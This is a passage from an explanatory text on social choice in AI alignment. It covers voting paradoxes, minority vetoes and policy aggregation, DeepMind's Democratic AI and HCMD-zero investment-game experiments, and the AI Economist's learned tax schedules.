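Each objective still leads to its own policy. But now groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. In a vote on objectives, the sum beats the product, the product beats the minimum, and the minimum beats the sum. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each group's own preferences are consistent. If the council holds the votes one after another, whoever sets the order can choose the winner. The minimum wins if the first vote is between the sum and the product, while the sum wins if the first vote is between the product and the minimum.

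The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet five conditions at once. The rule must handle every possible set of individual rankings, always return a consistent collective ranking, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, rank any two options without regard to how people rank the others, and not let one person's preferences always decide the result.

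Many voting rules don't meet the condition about other options. One is the Borda count, which gives an option points according to its place in each ranking. Suppose three of five residents prefer total income to the income of the poorest household, and the other two prefer the reverse. Total income wins. Then somebody adds a third objective, the average income of the two poorest households, and everyone ranks it just below the income of the poorest household. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, total income gets 6 points and the income of the poorest household gets 7, so the winner changes even though nobody has changed their mind about the two original objectives.

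A council can end up using the Borda count without choosing it. A common way to process pairwise comparisons, especially in training language models, is to pool everyone's answers and fit one score to each option, with larger gaps in score where the answers are more lopsided. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited answers and no restrictions on the scores, this method ranks options exactly as the Borda count does. It also has the Borda count's problem with near-duplicate options. If an analyst first replaces the answers on each pair with the majority's choice, a step that looks like data cleaning, the method becomes the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win.

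### When lying pays

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to a vote on three objectives, and the first set of utilities shows how a voter can gain from a false ballot. Suppose the town chooses the objective by pairwise majority and uses the sum if there is a cycle. If everyone votes honestly, the product wins, the designer picks policy B, and group 1 gets 7.

Group 1 can do better by lying. Its true order is sum, product, minimum, but it reports sum, minimum, product. The minimum now beats the product with the votes of groups 1 and 3. The product still beats the sum, and the sum still beats the minimum, so there is a cycle and the town falls back on the sum. The designer picks A, so group 1 gets 12 and group 3 drops from 4 to 2. Group 3 could have prevented this by falsely ranking the product first, which would have made the product win.

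To vote like this, a group has to know roughly how the others will vote. In a single secret ballot it might have to guess, but if the vote is held every year, it can learn from earlier results. Ratings don't solve the problem either. If the council adds up scores from 0 to 10, a group that mildly prefers one objective has an incentive to give it 10 and the others 0. A broader theorem by Gibbard also covers such ballots.

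Arrow's theorem shows that any rule fails for some set of rankings, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite's shows that in some situation a voter could gain by misreporting their preferences. Neither shows how often these problems occur. How much they matter in a particular town depends on what its residents want and what they know about one another.

### Restricting the ballot or the preferences

The simplest way to avoid both theorems is to put only two objectives on the ballot, but the result then depends heavily on who chooses the two. If the ballot offers the sum and the minimum, the first town chooses the sum and gets policy A, even though a majority prefers policy B.

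A better way keeps more options and relies on a pattern in people's preferences. The sum, the product and the minimum lie on a line, from least to most concern for the worst off. Suppose each voter has a favourite point on that line and likes other points less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. A majority then always prefers the median voter's favourite to any alternative, so there are no cycles. In the first set of utilities, no group ranks the product last, so the preferences are single-peaked and the middle option wins. In the second set, group 3 ranks the product last, which creates the cycle. A real voter might do the same if, for example, she thinks the town should either pursue growth or properly protect the poorest, but not compromise between the two.

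If preferences are single-peaked, the council can also remove the incentive to exaggerate by using the median of people's reports. A player in the apple-picking game can pull the average toward the value they prefer by exaggerating, but they can't do this with the median. If five players report 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the median is 0.5, and it stays there if the last player reports 1.0 instead. That player can move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which moves it away from the value they prefer.

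Taking the median works when answers vary along a single line. The heart-transplant study has six weights, and with that many dimensions there is generally no set of weights that beats all the others by majority vote. The median also gives no extra influence to people who would suffer badly from the result, which is a problem for minorities.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only people's rankings. The sum, the product and the minimum also use the sizes of people's utilities, so they always give a consistent order, and their order of any two options does not depend on what else is on the ballot. But somebody has to decide how one person's utility compares with another's.

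Suppose group 3 multiplied its utilities in the first set by ten, to 20, 40 and 50. Its preferences are the same, but the sum now picks C instead of A, and the minimum picks B instead of C. The product still picks B, because multiplying one group's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten. However, if group 3 instead adds 10 to each of its original utilities, the product switches to A, while the sum's choice doesn't change. Neither change affects majority voting, which uses only the order in which each group ranks the options.

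Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that a person's choices can never reveal the scale of their utilities, because someone whose utilities were all twice as large would choose the same things. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale themselves. Zilberstein and colleagues make each person's weights add up to 1, and Ge and colleagues give everyone's vector of weights the same length.

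Another common fix sets everyone's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. In the first town, group 1 then scores 1, 0.29 and 0 for policies A, B and C, group 2 scores 0.5, 1 and 0, and group 3 scores 0, 0.67 and 1. B now has the highest total, with 1.95 points against 1.5 for A. This rescaling gives the 7 points group 1 had at stake the same weight as group 2's 2 points. That is fair if the original numbers meant nothing, but if group 1 really stood to lose more than three times as much, it has good reason to complain.

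For taxes, the council could avoid the guesswork by measuring income instead of utility. Adding up incomes would then treat 1,000 as worth the same to a household with 20,000 as to one with 120,000, which few people believe.

### Giving minorities a veto

Zhang and colleagues list respect for minority views among the open problems of the voting stage. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, object to one natural safeguard, which is to require broad approval, say from 60% of voters. They argue that the approval figure would be the same whether the other 40% mildly disliked an option for unrelated reasons or were a united group who would all suffer badly from it.

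Their remedy builds on the economist Hervé Moulin's idea of giving each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share s of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − s of the options to it. With ten options, for example, a third of the voters can block any option if they all prefer at least seven others to it, so if they agree on the three worst options, they can block all three. Moulin proved that giving groups more veto power than this would sometimes let them block every option.

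With only three objectives on the ballot, a third of the voters cannot block any of them, because they would have to prefer more than two others to it and there are only two. In the first town, group 3 therefore cannot veto the sum. To protect a group of that size, a council would need a longer ballot, for instance ten points along the line from the sum to the minimum.

A pure veto can also eliminate every option except one that nobody approves of, even when almost everyone approves of almost every option. Dong and colleagues describe such a case and therefore stop voters from helping to block an option they approve of. In a further version, a minority's power to block an option also shrinks as more of the other voters approve of it. The council can name the group that blocked each excluded option. On five datasets, including political elections and moral dilemmas, the rules that don't guarantee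 minority protection failed to protect minorities.

### Voting on every possible plan

Alamdari and colleagues apply voting and vetoes to a decision-maker's complete plan of action, without requiring people to agree on an objective first. For example, a planner might decide every day which warehouse to inspect, while each member of the public cares about different warehouses. Even a modest problem has too many plans for anyone to rank, so the researchers describe each plan by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. All possible plans then form a solid shape with flat sides, and each person's utility rises steadily in one direction across it.

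A plan's rank for a person depends on how much of the shape's volume is taken up by plans she likes less. If those plans fill 80% of the volume, the plan ranks above 80% of all plans for her. The Borda count adds up each plan's percentages across everyone. In a proportional veto with ten people, each person in turn cuts off about a tenth of the shape, starting from the end she likes least, and the planner chooses from what remains. The scale of anyone's utilities doesn't affect these methods, because stretching a person's scale doesn't change the order in which she ranks the plans.

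The approach also gives a guarantee that the impossibility theorems don't rule out. There is always a plan that everyone prefers to at least 1/e (about 37%) of all plans, however many people there are and whatever they want. The proof picks the plan at the shape's centre of mass. Any flat cut through the centre of mass of a solid without dents leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so at least that share of plans lies on the side each person likes less.

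Suppose three districts have to share an airport's night flights, and each wants as few as possible. If they split the flights evenly, each district prefers the result to 44% of all possible splits, because those would give it more than a third of the flights. Any other split gives at least one district more than a third, so that district prefers the result to fewer than 44% of possible splits. As the number of districts grows, the percentage for an even split falls towards 37% but never goes below it.

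A plan that everyone prefers to just 37% of the alternatives is a weak result, and the centre of mass ignores what people want. The researchers therefore search for the plan that everyone prefers to the largest possible share of the alternatives, which may be far higher than 37%. Computers can do this fairly quickly. It is much harder to find the plan that gives the most people their favourite result. The researchers prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can come close to the best answer in every case, though general-purpose optimisation software solved the examples they tried.

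Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulation of five warehouses in which the planner could inspect one warehouse at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers gave their utilities random scales. They measured inequality by the Gini index, where 0 means everyone does equally well relative to their own best and worst results. Maximising the sum gave 0.44 and almost ignored one person. Maximising the minimum gave 0.29, because a person could look worst off just from having a larger scale. The Borda count and the search for the highest shared percentage both gave about 0.02.

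The random scales made this outcome likely. If a person's numbers were large because an accident at her warehouse would really hurt her more, the planner would be right to give her more attention, and the rules based on volume would wrongly treat her like everyone else. The percentages also depend on which plans count as possible, so adding many bad plans to the shape would make every sensible plan look better to everyone.

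Taxes raise another difficulty, because the guarantee relies on the planner being able to mix two plans and get a result halfway between them. This works for warehouses, which don't react to the plan, but taxpayers change their behavior in response to a tax. In the town with three households, the poorest has 20,000 with no tax and 30,000 with a 100% tax, but a 50% tax gives it 30,000 rather than the halfway figure of 25,000. The council could restore the guarantee by drawing the tax rate by lot, because an even draw between two rates has an expected result halfway between theirs. Residents would then have to accept a tax that they had agreed to only as one of several possible draws.

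## Training a policy on the votes of people who have played under it

A resident who votes on a tax she has never paid has to guess how it will affect her. In two experiments, researchers at Google DeepMind avoided this problem by letting people play a game for money under two mechanisms before voting on which to keep. An AI designer then learned to produce mechanisms that win such votes. The researchers didn't have to pick a social welfare function, because the designer's objective was the number of votes its mechanisms won.

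### The public investment game

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a four-player game that lasts ten rounds. At the start of each round, one player always gets 10 coins, and the other three all get the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and a mechanism determines how much of it each player gets back.

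The researchers started with three simple mechanisms. Equal sharing, which they call "strict egalitarian", gives each player a quarter of the fund. Proportional sharing ("libertarian") gives players 1.6 coins for every coin they put in. Relative sharing ("liberal egalitarian") divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that players put in, so someone who contributes 4 out of 4 gets as much as someone who contributes 10 out of 10.

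The table shows how many coins each player holds after one round if the rich player starts with 10 coins and the other three with 4 each. The poorer players contribute all their coins in both cases.

| Mechanism | Rich player contributes 10: rich player | Rich player contributes 10: each poorer player | Rich player contributes 0: rich player | Rich player contributes 0: each poorer player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
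| Equal sharing | 8.8 | 8.8 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Proportional sharing | 16.0 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Relative sharing | 8.8 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

Under equal sharing, a coin put into the fund grows to 1.6 coins, but the player who put it in gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.4. So each player does better by keeping their coins and taking a share of what the others put in. If everyone else contributes, the rich player ends up with 14.8 coins by keeping theirs, instead of 8.8, and a poorer player who keeps theirs ends up with 11.2. If all four players keep their coins, the fund is empty and the poorer players are left with 4 coins each.

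Proportional sharing removes this temptation, because every coin returns 1.6 coins to its owner. But the rich player still ends the round with two and a half times as much as each of the others, and the gap between them grows from 6 coins to 9.6.

Relative sharing closes the gap if everyone contributes everything. But the rich player gets back only 8.8 coins if he contributes 10, so he does better by keeping them, which leaves the others a much smaller fund to divide.

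Real players' behavior roughly matched these numbers. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over the ten rounds under equal sharing and rose under proportional sharing. Under relative sharing, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others had less.

### How Democratic AI trained its mechanism

A designer that learns by trial and error needs far more games than people could play. Koster and colleagues therefore trained behaviour clones on 4,809 ten-round games from earlier pilot studies. A clone uses what all four players have received, contributed and got back so far to predict how likely a player is to contribute each possible number of coins in the next round.

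The clones also had to vote. In the pilot studies, the best predictor of a player's vote was how much the fund had paid her relative to the coins she started with. The researchers turned this into a formula:

P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

R_A is the player's payout from the fund under mechanism A divided by her starting coins, added up over ten rounds, and R_B is the same for mechanism B. Suppose A pays a player one coin more per round than B. If she starts each round with 4 coins, R_A exceeds R_B by 10 × 1/4 = 2.5, and she votes for A with a probability of 97%. If she starts with 10 coins, the difference is only 1 and the probability is 80%. The designer can therefore gain votes by moving a coin from the rich player to a poorer one, and the poorer players also outnumber the rich one three to one.

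The formula ignores the coins that players keep. If a rich player contributes 10 coins and gets 8.8 back, he loses 1.2, yet the formula counts the 8.8 in the mechanism's favour. If he keeps all 10, it counts zero. The formula therefore rewards the designer for drawing out contributions, including some that leave the contributor worse off. Koster and colleagues' preprint offers some support for the formula in its analysis of real players' later votes. Relative payout helped to predict votes in comparisons with all four rival mechanisms they examined, while the raw number of coins paid out helped in only two. Models that included inequality or other players' payouts fitted the votes less well.

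The designer was a neural network. It took as input how many coins each player had received and contributed in the current round, and it returned the four players' shares of the fund. The researchers gave it no memory of earlier rounds so that they could describe the resulting rule in simple terms.

The designer also needed an opponent in the elections, so Koster and colleagues defined a family of simple mechanisms with two settings. The first is how much a player's payout depends on her own contribution rather than the others', and the second is whether contributions count in coins or as a fraction of what the player had. When the clones voted on pairs of these mechanisms, relative sharing beat all the others, and there were no cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

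The designer therefore trained against relative sharing. In each step, clones played hundreds of games under both mechanisms and cast 2,048 votes. The designer then shifted towards ways of dividing the fund that won more votes. Over 10,000 steps, it learned from more than 20 million simulated votes.

### How people voted

The researchers then recruited new groups of four on crowdsourcing websites in the UK and the US. Each group played ten practice rounds with equal sharing, then ten rounds under "referee A" and ten under "referee B". One referee was the AI's mechanism and the other was a rival mechanism. Each player then voted for one referee, and the group played four more rounds for money. A referee's chance of running those last rounds equalled its share of the votes (75% for three votes out of four), so nobody could gain by voting for the referee they liked less.

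| Rival | Votes for the AI's mechanism | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Proportional sharing | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Relative sharing | 951 of 1,768 | 54% |
| Mechanism trained on "rational" players | 421 of 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 244 players recruited | 62% |

For relative sharing, the journal article reports 951 of 1,744 votes, or 54.5%. But the preprint's breakdown adds up to 1,768 votes, and only that figure is consistent with the researchers' reported total of 4,776 participants.

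Relative sharing, an idea that philosophers had already proposed, was the strongest rival to the AI's mechanism. Most of the AI's lead over it came from groups in which all four players had 10 coins, where the AI's mechanism won 64.5% of the votes. In those groups, relative sharing is the same rule as proportional sharing. Across the four kinds of unequal group, the AI's mechanism roughly tied with relative sharing, winning 711 of 1,396 votes, or 51%. In the most unequal of these, where the poorer players had 2 coins each, the AI's mechanism won only 43.5%.

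The clones had predicted that the AI's mechanism would win between 51% and 52% of the votes against relative sharing in every kind of group, but it lost in the most unequal groups and won clearly in the equal ones. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), suggests that it won in the equal groups because it paid generous contributors more than they had earned, which probably helped players find out sooner that contributing pays.

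Koster and colleagues also tested whether they needed human data. They trained a second mechanism on simulated players who learn to maximise their own earnings. In unequal groups, this mechanism paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. It lost the vote among real people because the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. In groups with equal coins, the two mechanisms did about equally well.

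The researchers conclude that human data may be crucial for this kind of design. But Tacchetti and colleagues describe another study of the same game in which a mechanism trained only with simulated learners also encouraged real groups to contribute.

In the last test, the AI competed against human referees. The researchers trained 61 former players for up to an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The players, who started with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, preferred the AI's mechanism by 62% to 38%. The referees tied payouts less closely to what people had contributed, and in particular gave too little to poorer players who had contributed generously. Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment. But the referees had only three full practice games and a short refresher, and nobody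 has shown how the AI would do against people who design such rules for a living.

### The rule it found

The AI's mechanism is close to relative sharing but much harsher on players who put in less than about half of their coins. These players got almost nothing back.

Suppose the rich player contributes 4 of his 10 coins and the other three each contribute all 4 of theirs. The 16 coins in the fund grow to 25.6. Relative sharing would pay the rich player 3.0 coins and each of the others 7.5. The AI's mechanism would pay him next to nothing, so each of the others would get up to 8.5. He put in as many coins as each of them did, but the mechanism treats him as a free rider because he could have given more.

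Koster and colleagues point out that this policy combines ideas from different political traditions. It makes up for unequal starting points, as many on the left would want, and ties people's income to what they put in, as many on the right would want. In the experiments, it balanced the group's total earnings and equality well. The penalty also helps with the main weakness of relative sharing, which is that the rich player has little reason to contribute.

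### HCMD-zero: starting without a rival or old data

Democratic AI needed thousands of pilot games and a strong opponent to train against. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this approach as circular. The designer needs good models of people to find a good mechanism, but can only learn how people behave under a good mechanism after finding one. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) therefore began with a random mechanism and improved it by repeating a cycle of four steps.

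The first step, "acquire", collects data by having a group play two ten-round games under the same mechanism and vote for the one it preferred. The games differ only in how the players happened to behave, so the vote shows what kind of game people like. If players usually prefer the game in which everyone contributed early, for example, the designer can look for a mechanism that makes such games more common.

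In the "model" step, the researchers train one network to predict contributions and another to predict votes. The vote model takes in what each of the four players received, contributed and got back in each of ten rounds, 120 numbers in all. It learns from the votes how much weight to give each number, rather than assuming that relative payout is what matters.

Next, in "optimise", the designer competes for the clones' votes against a copy of itself. The researchers limited it to 2,000 adjustments in every pass but the last, because the clones become less reliable as the mechanism moves away from those that real people have played under. The final step runs simulated elections between all the versions so far, and training stops if the newest no longer has a meaningful advantage.

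This took seven passes with 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000, or roughly $24 per person. It used 1,242 games, about a quarter as many as Democratic AI did.

Balaguer and colleagues tested the final mechanism against relative sharing with new players. It won 54.3% of the votes, almost the same share as Democratic AI. The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06 rather than 0.05), and they don't report how many people voted. The mechanism did about as well as relative sharing at encouraging contributions and limiting inequality. At best, people slightly preferred it, but a process that began with a random rule still managed to match the strongest simple one.

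The mechanism also came to resemble the one Democratic AI had found. In one case the researchers examined, the rich player had 10 coins and contributed nothing, while the others had 8 each and contributed 2. The fourth version gave the rich player about 17% of the fund, and the seventh gave him 6.1%. Equal sharing would have given him 25%, and relative sharing nothing. The final version also paid nothing for contributions below a certain threshold.

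People's behaviour changed along with the mechanism, so the researchers kept collecting data to keep the designer's model of its players up to date. Clones trained on only the first two batches of games predicted contributions in the fourth batch with 23% more error than clones trained on all four. Clones trained on the first three batches had 14% more error.

Balaguer and colleagues report that each version won more votes than the one before, but those votes came from simulated clones of people. The final version was the only one that real people compared with another mechanism.

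### Whether winning votes means matching people's values

Koster and colleagues present their method as a way to align AI with human values without researchers deciding what those values are. This has some merit, because telling the designer to maximise total earnings or equality would have imposed the researchers' own answer to a question on which people disagree. Still, they had to decide who would vote, which rival policies to offer and how to count the votes.

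Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority can use its votes at a minority's expense. They explain in their summary for DeepMind's website that they made the minority the better-off player, as in most societies. That player was also unusually well protected by having the most coins to withhold, which is why the mechanism trained on rational players failed.

A poor minority would have no such protection. In a group of three players with 10 coins each and one with 2, if everyone contributes everything, proportional sharing pays the rich players 16 coins each and the poor player 3.2. A mechanism could pay the poor player nothing and raise the others' payout to about 17.1 each. If he then stopped contributing, the others would still get 16 each, as much as under proportional sharing. They could vote for this mechanism three to one, and none of the five kinds of group in the final tests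 would have revealed the problem.

Koster and colleagues suggest that researchers could add protections for minorities to the designer's objective, much as constitutions limit what a majority can do. This would probably help, but somebody would have to choose the protections, and researchers used votes to avoid making that kind of choice.

It is also unclear how much the votes reflect people's values. After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees, such as which was fairer and which would make everyone better off. Their answers about which referee would make *them* better off predicted their votes by far the best. Koster and colleagues conclude that people voted mostly, though not only, out of self-interest. The designer's score is therefore closer to a count of how many people gain than to a measure of what people think is right.

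The jury theorem offers a reason to trust majorities even when individual voters are unreliable. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is contested when people are voting on values. The paper adds that supporters of democratic alignment would also have to show that rule by experts could not bring the same benefits. The theorem fits the investment game especially badly because players who vote for their own interests are each answering a different question.

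A vote can also matter because people may accept a decision if they had a say in it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes systems that respond to people's combined preferences from democratic processes in which people actively endorse the principles a system follows. He argues that endorsement can make decisions legitimate, and that AI systems operating on a national or international scale may need it. The players in the investment game made a much smaller commitment when they endorsed a referee for four more rounds.

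The stakes were also small, since a session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid at most £8. The researchers assigned the coins at random, and people might be less willing to share money they had earned. The votes also could not reflect any harm that appeared only after the last round.

The players also did not know the rules they were voting on. They saw what each referee paid out but were not told how the payouts were calculated, and ten rounds may not be enough to work that out. On average, players called the AI's mechanism more "transparent and predictable" than equal sharing, even though equal sharing is completely predictable because it always gives everyone a quarter. If a player had read that the AI's mechanism gives almost nothing to people who contribute less than half, she might have found it too harsh, even if she liked playing under it.

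Koster and colleagues accept that people might have reacted differently to a description of the mechanism, and that some AI-designed mechanisms may be impossible to put into words. They also leave open whether players would have preferred a human referee if they had known which one was human. These questions would be hard to leave open for a tax, because people need to know the rates to plan and to challenge mistakes.

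Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI". They describe the project as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. In their view, democracy also needs political leaders, organised groups and public debate, in which people may change their minds about what they want. A designer that counts people's existing preferences does not allow for this.

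Several of the DeepMind researchers have since conceded much of the point. Tacchetti and colleagues write that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, and they hope language models can help people deliberate as well as vote. Koster and colleagues had already said they were not proposing government by AI. They see the method as a way to find mechanisms that people might like, and would let elected representatives decide whether to adopt one.

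People could still try to influence what the AI proposes. The voting lottery gives players no reason to misreport which of two referees they prefer, but Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will train a mechanism may play differently to steer it, much as a taxpayer may earn less this year to avoid a higher rate next year.

Perhaps the most important limitation of HCMD-zero, according to Balaguer and colleagues, is that real people have to live under unfinished mechanisms while it learns. This is harmless in a half-hour game, but a town that followed the same procedure would start with a randomly chosen tax. They suggest ruling out harmful mechanisms in advance, for instance by training first on simulated data.

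## Searching for policies with reinforcement learning

A designer that learns on simulated people can try a ruinous tax without harming real people, so it can start with random guesses. The two-level search is difficult because the participants are usually still learning how to respond while the designer is looking for better rules.

### Learning on two levels at once

Suppose the town with three households has voted to favour the poorest, and everyone has adapted to the 25% tax. The designer now tries 100%. At first the households work as before, so the town still earns 157,500 and the poorest household receives an equal share of 52,500, which looks far better than the result of any other tax. Once people notice that extra work no longer pays, they work less, and the poorest household ends up with 30,000, less than it would have under a 75% tax. A designer that relied on the first score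 would keep returning to the 100% tax.

The households face the same problem when the designer changes the tax. If it drops from 100% to zero, they keep working short hours for a while, and the town earns 90,000 instead of 180,000. During that time, a designer trying to raise total income would observe the same income under the best tax as under the worst.

It takes a lot of computation to let the participants settle into stable behavior before scoring each tax. In the AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues built at the software company Salesforce and at Harvard, the designer sets rates for seven income brackets in steps of five percentage points. That allows about 1.8 billion tax schedules, far too many to train a new set of participants for each. Zheng and colleagues therefore train the designer and the participants at the same time. The participants can see the current tax rates, so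 a single neural network can learn to respond to many taxes without starting again whenever the rates change.

### One tax, several outcomes

Even with unlimited time, participants may settle into any of several patterns, as with the households that all work long weeks or all work short ones. Such a pattern is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that in a shared fishery, one equilibrium preserves the stock and another destroys it.

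This makes it hard to say how good a rule is. In an invented example, a gatherer can sell wood to a builder. Under a low tax, they earn 100 coins in total if both go to the market. If neither goes, neither has a reason to go alone, and they earn 60 in total working separately. Under a higher tax, the town buys any unsold wood, so the gatherer always goes and the builder follows, but paying for the scheme leaves them with 85 in total.

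Much of the theory of leader-follower games optimistically assumes that followers settle on the equilibrium the leader likes best. Under that assumption, the low tax is worth 100 and the designer chooses it. The assumption is reasonable if the leader can tell people which equilibrium to aim for and they have no reason to refuse, but a tax schedule includes no such instructions. A designer that assumed people would settle on the equilibrium it likes least would value the low tax at 60 and choose the higher tax.

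Reinforcement learning replaces the best-case assumption with a fixed procedure. The simulated gatherer and builder start with some strategy and learn by a set method, and the designer scores what they end up doing. The low tax averages 88 coins and wins if they end up trading in 70% of runs, but averages 80 and loses if they trade in only half. How often they trade depends on details of the learning program, such as how much it experiments, and real gatherers and builders might find each other more or less often.

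### Gathering, trading and building

The AI Economist's main test environment is a grid world called Gather-Trade-Build. In the 2021 version, Zheng and colleagues place four simulated workers on a 25-by-25 grid or ten on a 40-by-40 grid. The workers collect wood and stone, trade them in a market, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill.

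Every action costs effort, and building costs ten times as much as taking a step. A worker's utility rises with its coins and falls with its effort:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the number of coins the worker has, L is its total effort, and η is 0.23, so each extra coin adds slightly less utility than the one before. The first 100 coins add about 45 to a worker's utility, and the next 100 add about 32.

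The workers learn to specialise without being programmed to. Those with little building skill gather and sell wood and stone, while the most skilled buy materials and build houses. Without taxes, this produces many houses and very unequal incomes.

A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the designer sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, which copy the 2018 US federal brackets with one coin equal to 1,000 dollars. At the end of the year, the workers share the revenue equally. The designer can see what the workers own and trade, but not how skilled they are. Real tax authorities likewise observe what people earn, but not what they could earn.

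The designer's main objective multiplies equality by productivity:

score = equality × productivity

productivity = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N

equality = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × productivity)

Here x₁ to x_N are the coins the N workers hold after tax and redistribution. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. If four workers hold 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, productivity is 200, the Gini index is 0.5 and equality is one third, so the score is about 66.7.

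Multiplied out, the formula implies a strong value judgement. However many workers there are, the poorest worker's coins count double and the richest worker's count for nothing. With four workers, the score is 2 times the coins of the poorest, 4/3 times those of the second poorest, and 2/3 times those of the third, added together. In the example, that is 20 + 26.7 + 20 + 0. The richest worker's success raises the designer's score only through the tax it brings in. The score also ignores effort, so a tax that drives people to exhaustion for a few more coins would count as an improvement.

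Zheng and colleagues also test an objective that does count effort. They call it utilitarian, but it divides each worker's utility by that worker's income before adding the results together, so it favours the poor much more than a plain sum would.

### Training the workers before the designer

If the workers and the designer all start learning from scratch together, training tends to fail. Almost everything an untrained worker does takes effort and earns nothing, so it may learn to stand still. A high random tax makes this more likely. Zheng and colleagues therefore stagger the training in three stages, although they count the second and third as a single phase.

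The first stage has no taxes and lasts tens of millions of steps. The penalty for effort rises gradually while the workers learn to earn a living.

The second stage introduces taxes that are close to random. The highest permitted rate starts at 10% and rises to 100% over 27 million steps. To keep the taxes varied, the training program gives the designer a bonus for being unpredictable, a technique called entropy regularisation. The workers experience a wide range of tax schedules and learn to take the rates into account.

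As the bonus shrinks over the first 50 million steps with taxes, the designer increasingly optimizes for its objective. In this third stage, the workers and the designer learn jointly until they have completed a billion steps with taxes, or about ten million simulated tax years. In the 2022 journal version, Zheng and colleagues report that the designer fails to improve if the bonus shrinks too quickly, because its scores are misleading until the workers have learned to respond sensibly. Even with these precautions, the designer's score swings widely early in training.

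Training one designer for one world and one objective takes a billion steps. The researchers used six worlds and two objectives, and repeated each combination five or ten times. That required 80 training runs and about 80 billion steps, even though each economy had at most ten people.

### The formula it had to beat

The main rival is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate at each income z, meaning the rate on the next coin earned:

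τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) × e(z))

A higher tax rate at income z collects money from everyone who earns more than z but discourages extra work only among people who earn about z. G(z) is the value, in the objective, of a coin for people above z relative to a coin for the average person. α(z) is large if many people earn about z and few earn more. e(z) is the elasticity, the percentage by which incomes rise when people keep 1% more of each extra coin. The rate should therefore be high where the people above z are so rich that another coin for them adds little to the objective, and low where many people would respond by working less. If G is 0.4 and α is 2, for example, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 26%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9%.

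In Gather-Trade-Build, Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity in Saez's formula from incomes and tax rates in the usual way and got about 0.87. When they tried many values in the formula and kept the one that gave the best result, they got about 3. They attribute much of the gap to trade. A higher tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins directly affects only the most skilled builder, who responds by buying less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the gatherers earn less although they never pay that rate. Saez's analysis assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't change what others earn.

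### What the designer found

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. In this simpler economy, 100 workers each choose once how many hours to work, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's wage. The Saez formula gives the optimal tax schedule there, and the designer learned nearly the same schedule, with nearly the same welfare. A faulty search would probably have failed this test. However, the test leaves out trade and the passage of time, which are the reasons for using reinforcement learning.

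The best tax in Gather-Trade-Build is unknown, so the researchers could only compare the designer with other tax schedules. The designer made gains over the Saez formula.

| Version of the study | Workers | Equality × productivity | Income-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 16% | Not the training objective |
| 2021 and 2022 | 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues also found that the learned taxes raised equality by 47% compared with no tax, while productivity fell by only 11%. They estimated the elasticity in the Saez formula by regression in that version, but used the best elasticity they could find in later ones. This stronger baseline may explain part of the drop from 16% to 12%, though they also changed the simulation and trained for longer.

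The figures for equality times productivity somewhat overstate the designer's lead over the Saez formula, which was designed to maximise a weighted sum of utilities rather than that product. On income-weighted utility, which is closer to the formula's objective, the lead with ten workers is only 2%. With ten workers, the US federal schedule often beat the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and in one of the six worlds the learned taxes had no statistically significant lead over the US schedule. Later work has matched the AI Economist with much simpler search methods.

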